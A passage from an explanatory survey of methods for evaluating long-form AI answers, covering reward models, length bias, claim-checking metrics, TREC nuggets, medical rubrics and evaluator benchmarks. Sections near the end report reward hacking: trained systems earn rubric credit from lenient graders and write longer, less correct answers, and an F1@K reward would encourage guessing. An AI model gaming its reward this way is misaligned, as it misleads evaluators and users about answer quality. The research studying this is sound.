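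The researchers blame the noise in votes, the different style of model-written answers and the lack of irrelevant answers in the training data. Almost everyone who replies on Stack Exchange at least addresses the question, so a model trained on those replies learns little about judging whether an answer is on topic. The training data also included no comparisons between human and model-written answers.

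They therefore wrote six rules, which they call axioms, for building pairs in which one answer should be better for a known reason. Human annotators then compared samples of these pairs. The last column shows how often they chose the answer that was supposed to be better.

| Axiom | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Annotators who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | Human answer with more votes | Human answer with fewer votes | 79.1% |
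| 1. Relevance | Answer to the question | Answer to a related question | 73.9% |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT answer written with search results | ChatGPT answer written without them | 57.4% |
| 3. Truthfulness | ChatGPT answer written with search results | The same answer with its claims falsified | 74.5% |
| 4. Relevant evidence | ChatGPT answer based on relevant passages | ChatGPT answer based on irrelevant passages | 89.0% |
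| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | Answer with fewer votes than either | 80.3% |

The check for axiom 0 compared the best and worst human answers. The check for axiom 5 used the top-voted answer as the competing answer, which is harder to beat than the answers used in training.

For axiom 1, the researchers found the ten most similar questions that weren't paraphrases and used their answers as the rejected ones, favoring those with many votes. The baldness question might be paired with a popular answer about why hair turns gray. Such an answer is well written and about the right length, so the model has to compare its content with the question. For axiom 3, ChatGPT split an answer into separate claims, made each one false but believable, and rejoined them. "More sensitive to DHT" could become "less sensitive". For axiom 5, the researchers discarded combinations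 that just pasted the two answers together.

They excluded any type of pair on which annotators chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time. This rule excluded the defining pair for axiom 2, because ChatGPT could often answer Stack Exchange questions without searching. The axiom could still contribute easier pairs, such as an answer written with search results paired with the lowest-rated human answer, on which annotators agreed 88.8% of the time.

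In these checks, the annotators preferred an answer to a different question in about a quarter of cases, and chose the falsified answer over the top-voted human one 39% of the time. GPT-4 chose the falsified answer in only 13% of cases. That choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some top-voted answers may have been poor, but many annotators evidently missed fluent false claims.

Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, Rosset and colleagues used a margin loss:

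loss = max(0, margin − (score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer))

For two human-written answers, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so a clear win requires a larger score gap than a narrow one. With 40 votes against 10, the margin is log 4, or about 0.6. If the preferred answer scores 0.4 higher, the loss is 0.2. Once the gap reaches 0.6, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. Pairs with model-written answers have no votes, so their margin is fixed at 0.25. Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap does not translate into a probability.

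### How small the lead over GPT-4 is

The researchers tested the result on their 500 research questions, such as how biodiversity benefits society. They collected seven answers to each from GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models, some with web search. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the majority of annotators.

| Evaluator | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Votes only (axiom 0) | 38.3% |
| Axioms 0 and 1 | 34.2% |
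| Axioms 0 to 2 | 56.5% |
| Axioms 0 to 4 | 65.9% |
| Axioms 0 to 5 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% |

The votes-only model was right only about 38% of the time, well below chance. It tended to rank answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, first and GPT-4's near the bottom. Adding off-topic human answers to the training data didn't fix this. Agreement rose above 50% only when training included model-written answers, which suggests that their unfamiliar style was a large part of the problem.

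The full model has only 220 million parameters, so matching GPT-4 was impressive in 2023. But its lead was 1.4 points, which is smaller than each figure's margin of error of about two points. That margin assumes roughly 2,250 pairs, or about 250 for each of nine combinations of answers, which is consistent with the reported percentages.

The small model's lead over GPT-4 also depends on how the researchers counted ties. GPT-4 gave both answers the same score on 8.9% of pairs, while the annotators had no tie option. Rosset and colleagues define agreement as giving the higher score to the majority's choice, which, read literally, counts every tie as a miss. If so, giving half credit for ties would raise GPT-4's agreement to 69.9%, and excluding them would raise it to 71.8%, both higher than the small model's 66.8%.

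The individual results fit that reading. GPT-4 fell far behind the small model on only two of the nine combinations, by 15.6 and 20.0 points, and these were the two on which it tied most often. Half credit for ties would narrow those gaps but not close them, so the small model was probably better on some kinds of pair. GPT-4 had the advantage of scoring all the answers to a question together after writing a critique of each, whereas the small model scored each answer on its own.

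The small model also scored 58.1% on WebGPT's comparisons, close to the results of Xu and colleagues, who had trained on WebGPT data. A much larger public model from the OpenAssistant project scored 76.5%, but its training data included those comparisons.

### What one score cannot express

A reward model places every answer to a question on one scale, however carefully researchers choose the training pairs. Suppose three annotators compare three answers, and each annotator cares about only one quality.

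| What the annotator values | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Ease of understanding | C | A | B |

Three annotators can each rank answers A, B and C consistently even though two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these nine choices are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

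A model that reads both answers and picks a winner, like the GPT-3 model above, could reproduce this cycle because it doesn't score answers on a common scale. But best-of-N sampling needs a top answer, which a cycle doesn't have. MultiPref can't show how common such cycles are because it has only two replies per prompt.

Equal scores also can't show whether readers are evenly split or indifferent. Either answer will do if readers are indifferent, but if they are firmly divided between a short answer about baldness and a long one, a developer might want the system to ask what the reader needs.

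Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often fail to give similar scores to two answers when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including one that predicted the average score, from 1 to 5, of each HelpSteer2 answer. The model's predictions for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The difference was 0.86 when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

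Reward models are usually trained on the majority's choice, which could explain this because it hides the minority's view. But training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. A Bradley-Terry model trained this way on MultiPref became less confident in general, even on pairs where annotators agreed, so a small difference in scores still didn't indicate disagreement.

### Predicting a range of opinions

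Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict how opinions of a reply vary. Their mean-variance model gives each reply an average score and a variance for how widely opinions spread. The difference between two replies' scores therefore has a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single value. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training makes the predicted shares of these labels as close as possible to the annotators' labels.

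Suppose two replies have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties and a significant preference from 45% of annotators, split evenly between the two replies. A standard reward model would give the two replies equal scores in both cases.

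The researchers also trained a classification model on HelpSteer2. For each reply, it predicts the share of annotators who will give each score from 1 to 5, and a reply is likely to be divisive if both 1 and 5 are probable.

AUROC shows how well each model detected divisive pairs. It is the probability that a random divisive pair ranks higher on a measure of divisiveness than a random pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. For standard models, the measure was how close the two answers' scores were.

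| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. The mean-variance model did this on MultiPref without losing accuracy, while the classification model lost two or three points of accuracy on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, because with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, the mean-variance model still has a 38.5% chance of ranking a divisive pair below one that annotators agreed on. Skywork, a larger public reward model, scored 0.494 on MultiPref, so the gain over it was only about 0.12.

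Even so, the classification model identified some recognizable problems. The researchers used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, by divisiveness and read the top 50. On 21 of them, some systems refused and others did not, and another 8 were underspecified.

These models can distinguish evenly split annotators from indifferent ones, but they can't represent a cycle, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reply with a higher average score always wins more than half of its comparisons against a lower-scoring one, so the average scores put all replies in one order. Nobody has shown the same gain on explanations, only on general chatbot prompts.

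### Rewards for parts of an answer

A single label can also hide which part of a long answer is good or bad. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in answers to ambiguous factual questions from ASQA. They then trained three reward models. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer.

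One example is the question of whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The system first writes that water takes longer to boil there, which is relevant but wrong, so the sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The system then correctly writes that water boils at a lower temperature there, and this sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality. The answer as a whole receives +0.3 for completeness. A preference model would give only one score for the whole answer, so the training algorithm would have no direct signal about which sentence was wrong.

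Marking the errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs, and annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on overall preferences. This supports the idea that a narrower question is easier to learn, but Wu and colleagues built the completeness pairs from the marked omissions, so the better answer in each pair may also have been more obvious.

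They trained a small language model with each kind of reward and had people compare the answers to 200 questions. The model trained with separate rewards gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, with 71% ties. The overall result was closer, with 61 wins (30.5%), 49 losses (24.5%) and 45% ties, and the difference could be due to chance.

Separate rewards also show how the qualities trade off against each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer became 76% longer, and the completeness reward rose from 0.27 to 0.74. The system had started copying large parts of its source passages. Removing the factuality reward made answers shorter and more direct, but they contained many made-up details.

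The algorithm adds the weighted rewards together, which makes the trade-off between qualities explicit, but developers still have to decide how much each quality counts. As the weight on relevance fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, average answer length rose from 75 to 99 to 110, and the longer answers were more complete but less focused. Rewards computed from rubrics also require someone to decide what counts.

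### Length growth under optimization

Training systems on overall preferences tends to make answers longer, even if nobody asked for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on WebGPT comparisons, Stack Exchange votes, and RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

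They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If answers of 120 tokens score no better than before but the system now writes 220 tokens, the improvement comes from length. They also trained systems with a reward based only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained system beat the original one.

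| Data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain unrelated to length | Wins, reward model | Wins, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers before and after training had similar lengths. A version with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original system gave 15%, which is still low. The Stack Exchange answers couldn't get much longer because they were already near the length limit.

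The length-only results don't mean that any long answer would win. On WebGPT questions, the length-only system's answers averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the original system averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the length-only system had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively. Language models, not people, judged all these comparisons, and they may have favored length.

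Annotators had only a slight preference for longer answers in WebGPT's comparisons, choosing them 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated strongly with length (0.72 on average). The researchers found that the model learned little from most pairs and made its most confident predictions, right or wrong, where one answer was longer. Training a system against those scores further strengthened the tendency to favor length.

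Removing the length bias from the preference data had mixed results. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation between length and reward but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the system trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers and beat the standard one 57% of the time.

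Adding pairs in which one answer responds to a different question, similar to Rosset and colleagues' relevance pairs, worked better on WebGPT. Accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%, and the correlation with length fell to 0.35. The resulting system wrote 139 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with the standard system.

Later reward models can do much better than a rule of always choosing the longer answer, and both models in Chang and colleagues' 2025 test did. Answers may still grow longer during training, because an optimized system may produce answers quite unlike those in the test.

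### Reward models on much longer answers

The WebGPT answers are short compared with a report from a deep research system. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reward models that score such reports. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluators notice errors in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They generated answers to 100 prompts and made two copies of each. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy, and similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places in the other. They added one statement per 1,000 tokens, so that errors were as frequent in long answers as in short ones. An evaluator was right if it preferred the clean copy.

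The researchers compared a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, used as a judge. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer and was weakest on errors in the middle. The reward model was less affected by length but found errors more easily near the end. The researchers suspect that it learned to concentrate on later text because both texts in each training pair begin with the same prompt. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. But if a reward model misses errors near the start, training a system against it will do less to correct errors in the system's opening paragraphs.

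Long answers are expensive to label, so it would help if reward models could learn from shorter ones. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained separate models on each. Reward models that output a number performed about equally well on long answers whichever group they were trained on. Models that write out their verdict did better when trained on longer answers.

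Language models supplied the preference labels for the training pairs and most of the test, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model trained on people's choices between short answers would predict their choices between long ones. The labels may also be biased toward longer answers. In the test's question-answering items, preferred answers averaged 1,463 tokens and rejected ones 1,013.

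## Scoring by claims, key points and rubrics

A preference label and a reward model's score both reduce a long answer to one overall judgment. Evaluators can instead make many small judgments and add them up. With claim-based methods, they check whether each statement in the answer is supported, while with key points and rubrics, they start from the question and check whether the answer contains what it should. For an answer about baldness, a claim check could confirm that hair follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to the hormone DHT, but evaluators would need a list of key points to catch that the answer left out genetics.

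### Splitting an answer into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for short biographies and measured the share of "atomic facts" in each that Wikipedia supported. An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers labeled every fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. More than half of the facts that lowered Perplexity's score were irrelevant rather than unsupported.

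FActScore measures only precision, so an answer consisting of one correct sentence earns full marks. It also leaves out cases where a system declines to write a biography, as ChatGPT did 14% of the time. Every fact counts equally, however trivial. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because most of the facts in them can be checked against Wikipedia, which is less true of explanations.

Later methods use web search to cover more topics. SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) splits an answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones and searches Google for evidence on the rest. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that SAFE extracts too much, including "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one statement about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best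 such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a search supported only the first two, the statement would score 2 out of 4, but it would score 0 out of 1 if left whole.

VeriScore works in four steps:

1. A model reads each sentence in context and extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state in enough detail to check. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.
2. A program enters each claim into Google and collects up to ten results.
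3. A model decides whether the results support the claim.
4. The program counts the supported and unsupported claims.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues had told the raters to favor lists with little unverifiable content, and had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The result is therefore better evidence about how the two methods extract claims than about the complete methods.

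Language models can now split text into claims quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. There is less agreement on how finely to split the text. *ElementCheck* (2026) keeps whole sentences as its basic unit, partly to avoid the instability that splitting causes.

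A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, and they found 176 supported and only 9 contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague or no result covered part of it. VeriScore counts all 144 as unsupported, so a correct but obscure explanation loses as much credit as a false one.

### Precision, recall and the choice of K

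SAFE and VeriScore add a measure of recall so that very short answers don't automatically win. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table compares a short, fully supported answer with a longer one that contains some unsupported claims.

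| Answer | S | N | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| B | 24 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

Answer A wins when K is 10, B wins when K is 20, and they tie at 12.5. The right K can't be determined from the two answers because it depends on a preference about length, specifically how many facts a reader wants and how many doubtful ones the reader will accept to get them.

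A large K would also encourage a system to guess if developers used F1@K as a reward. For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 would gain, on average, from a claim with only a 35% chance of being supported.

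Researchers choose K in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) sets K at 100 and tells systems to give as many details as possible. With a median, an answer's score depends on which other models are compared, so adding a few wordy models can lower a short answer's score.

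Recall in this formula counts every supported claim, whether or not it matters. An answer about baldness could reach K supported claims with accurate facts about how fast hair grows.

### Claims in research reports

A claim in a research report may summarize several papers, so even specialists can find it difficult to check. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed questions in areas where they had published. Each specialist chose three of the resulting reports and labeled 40 claims in each. The researchers had hidden claims with known answers among them. Some of these were narrow statements that the cited source confirmed, but most were real sentences with an inserted error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

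The hidden set had about four false claims for every true one, so marking every claim as unsupported would have scored about 80%. The experts had no reason to expect so many errors, since only 27% of the test claims were unsupported, excluding the planted errors. Their score of 60.8% therefore mostly reflects how often they missed a planted error, and they may have done better on ordinary claims. It is still low for labels that researchers often treat as the truth.

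The experts then reviewed verdicts from AI agents that had searched for evidence, and changed a label only when the agent's case was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% over three rounds. In the first round, they corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims, while the agent misled them on 2.8%. Some of the improvement may have come just from looking at the claims again.

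Existing claim checkers did badly on the finished benchmark. SAFE scored 55.9% and VeriScore 52.5%, while marking every claim as supported would have scored about 60%. Both methods rely on short extracts from search results and tend to label a claim unsupported when they find nothing, so they correctly labeled only about 40% of the supported claims. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, searches for whole documents and uses follow-up questions to examine them. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, but it probably had an advantage because the experts had revised the labels after reading verdicts from the same checker. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a 200-claim report. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

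### Key points at TREC

A list of key points specifies which facts count, so an answer can't earn credit with irrelevant ones. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has used such lists since 2003 and calls the key points "nuggets". An assessor reads relevant documents, lists the facts that a good answer should contain, and marks each as "vital" or "okay". The assessor then reads every system's answer and records which nuggets it contains, however they are worded.

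*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could do this work. One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and one system answered that they captured people inland and sold them to Europeans. The table shows how this answer did on five nuggets from each of two longer lists. GPT-4o wrote the first list and checked the answer against it. For the second, an assessor edited a list drafted by GPT-4o and checked the answer by hand.

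| Nuggets | Vital nuggets fully covered | All nuggets fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Edited by an assessor | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The main TREC score counts only vital nuggets, so the answer gets 50% on the first sample and 100% on the second. If all nuggets counted, it would get 40% and 20%. The assessor's only vital nugget in this sample was that rulers sold enslaved people to European traders. GPT-4o's vital nuggets also included wars to capture more people and the exchange of captives for firearms.

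Assessors needed about 2.5 hours per query to write nuggets from scratch and about one hour to edit a GPT-4o draft. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic and human rankings of 45 system submissions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89 when assessors had edited drafts and 0.73 when they had written their own nuggets. The 0.73 is based on only 20 queries, but tau was still 0.83 on a 20-query sample of the edited lists, so the smaller number of queries seems to explain only part of the gap. The rest may be because assessors who edited a draft kept some of GPT-4o's ideas about what mattered.

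Agreement was much lower on which systems had answered a particular query best, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54. When assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched answers to them, the average tau for individual queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from choosing the nuggets.

### Rubrics from survey articles and physicians

A rubric can cover explanations, comparisons, limitations or tone as well as facts. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes its rubrics from survey articles, in which experts have summarized a field. GPT-4.1 mini turned these articles into 21,400 questions with 160,000 rubric items across 75 fields. For each question, the model wrote one list of items using the article and another from its own knowledge, then merged them and kept the eight it ranked highest. One item is whether the answer addresses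 the limitations of a scan in detecting small polyps. A judge scores each item from 0 (not covered) to 4 (completely covered), and all items have equal weight.

PhD-level annotators thought 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in the answer. But in only about 70% of cases did they think leaving an item out would make the answer worse. As a result, many items counted fully even though experts didn't think they mattered.

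When experts compared two systems' answers, they agreed with each other 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts 71% of the time on its own and 74% when its verdict was combined with rubric scores, which closed only about a quarter of the gap. The model also graded more leniently, rating items as completely covered 26% of the time, compared with 12% for the experts.

Coverage tends to rise with length. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word length guideline, answers from Perplexity's deep research system grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and coverage rose from 76% to 85%. The rubric doesn't measure whether readers would prefer the added coverage at that length.

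Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, created with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Meeting a criterion adds points, or subtracts them if the criterion describes something a reply should avoid. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible.

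To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI had physicians judge replies on 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.709, as Borgohain and Mariathas note. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which uses the same measure, explains that macro F1 is the average of separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so always choosing "met" would give 77% accuracy but a macro F1 of only about 0.44. The test doesn't show how reliable the grader is on the many criteria written for single conversations.

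Even experts' answers can score low on a rubric. On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 follow-up, physicians' answers scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4's scored 48.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians may have given worse answers or left out details that earn points but seemed unnecessary to them.

### Agreement on small judgments

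The most direct evidence that smaller units raise agreement comes from *LongEval*, a 2023 study led by Kalpesh Krishna. Annotators judged whether long summaries were faithful to their source, either as a whole or in small pieces. On one dataset, judging small pieces cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8 points. Some of this drop would occur even if people judged each piece no more reliably, because averaging many verdicts cancels random errors.

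People agree well on single facts. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the system. This corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.73 to 0.93, given how common each label was. Song and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.73 when they checked claims against search results. By comparison, Xu and colleagues' experts had kappas between 0.40 and 0.65 when choosing between whole answers.

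HealthBench's physicians also made small judgments, but their agreement was lower, with disagreement on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of cases as met, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.37. Deciding whether a reply states clearly enough that someone should seek emergency care requires an overall judgment of the reply, whereas checking whether Wikipedia supports a date is a narrow question with a fixed source.

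Better wording of the criteria would probably not remove most of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation depended on the particular case.

Judgments about small parts of an answer can be useful even when annotators don't fully agree, because they show what needs fixing. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2025) had experts mark errors in long answers, then trained a model to find and explain incomplete passages. When another model used this feedback to revise its answers, people preferred the revised versions 84% of the time.

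### Rubric scores as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics in place of a reward model. For each training question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually based on a reference answer, and labeled them essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. GPT-4o mini then graded each answer in one of two ways. It either checked each criterion separately, with the reward equal to the weighted share met, or read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked slightly better overall. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after training with different single-score rewards.

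| Basis for the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Training with physicians' rubrics did no better than training with rubrics a model wrote from a good reference answer. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. However, GPT-4o mini graded answers in both training and testing, and HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so the trained models may have become better at satisfying rubrics without giving better answers overall.

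Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that when GPT-4o mini supplied the reward for medical answers, it increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers hadn't met. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

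A better grader couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three strong models preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained system's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained system's answers about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. No people judged these answers, but language-model judges often favor longer ones, which makes their preference for the untrained system more convincing.

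Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that what the rubrics contain is partly responsible. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer included something, and less than 9% to whether its claims were correct or it left out unwanted material. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead blames the weighted sum, which lets minor items make up for a serious omission. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 points for each of four minor items of advice. One reply includes the emergency instruction and two minor items. Another includes all four minor items but not the instruction. Both earn 20 of 30 points. If the rubric instead groups the instruction with the first reply's two minor items and gives credit for the group only when all three are present,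 the first reply still earns 20 points but the second earns only 10.

The study tested this idea by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. With an ordinary weighted sum, the model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for an appropriate reply fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and its reply to "My baby has a fever" was nearly 11,000 characters long. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss, but shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference.

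The full method also cancels a group's credit under certain conditions, such as when an answer delays urgent care. It raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the appropriateness score to 36.8, but the latter is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Training on rubrics doesn't always do this kind of damage. In writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained with the weighted sum.

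### Who chooses the criteria

The main objection to these methods is that someone still has to decide what counts and by how much. People who agree on every small judgment may still weigh those judgments differently, but a rubric uses only one set of weights. Equal weights are also a choice, as in ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied, which averages four scores. Preference labels at least reflect the priorities of the people who compared the answers, whereas a few researchers or a language model may set the weights for a rubric.

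The exact choice of key points often matters little when comparing systems. TREC's automatic and human nuggets overlapped only in part but produced similar system rankings over many queries. This supports using rubrics to compare systems, but it is weaker support for using them to judge single answers, where agreement was much lower. Similar rankings also don't rule out a bias that both lists share, such as rewarding coverage without penalizing length.

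Another advantage is that the choices are visible. Someone who thinks K is too high can recalculate every score without collecting new judgments, while a preference label can't be broken down this way afterwards. But changing the weights can't reward a quality, such as conciseness, that no criterion covers.

Researchers can also learn the criteria or their weights from people's choices. Lv and colleagues used preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics, and Jahan and colleagues predicted preferences from nine features of an answer. This lets people influence how answers are scored, but if the labels come from a majority vote, the minority's priorities are still left out.

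Gunjal and colleagues' single-score method leaves the weighting to the judge, so the weighting is harder to see and depends on the judge model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges, given no rubrics, compared science answers from a trained and an untrained model. One judge preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time, and the other preferred them about 90% of the time.

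Yifei and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions on which experts were likely to agree. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate how much good answers to each question might vary, then removed the questions with high ratings. A rubric is easier to justify for the remaining questions, but the filter might remove a question like "What causes traffic?"

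## Benchmarks that test the evaluators

A benchmark for evaluators contains questions, two or more answers to each, and a ranking of those answers that was made in advance and is hidden from the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the share of items on which it reproduces the ranking. When a ranking is wrong, a good evaluator loses a point and a bad one may gain one.

Three benchmarks for long answers were mentioned earlier: *LFQA-E* by Fan and colleagues, *LFQA-HP-1M* by Jahan and colleagues, and *Long-form RewardBench* by Huang and colleagues. A fourth, SciArena-Eval, comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* presents a fifth, LongJudgeBench, whose texts average about 9,250 tokens.

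| Benchmark | Size | Source of labels | Ties | Human baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-E | 7,323 pairs | Annotators with a reference answer | A third label | 79.9% | 62.5% (GPT-5) |
| LFQA-HP-1M | 1.3 million pairs, about 1,400 used for testing | Mostly forum votes | No tie label | None | 69.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Long-form RewardBench | About 1,580 items | Language models, except in math | An evaluator's tie counts as wrong | None | 74.9% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
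| SciArena-Eval | 2,000 pairs | Researchers' votes | Left out | 82% agreement between experts | 65.1% (o3) |
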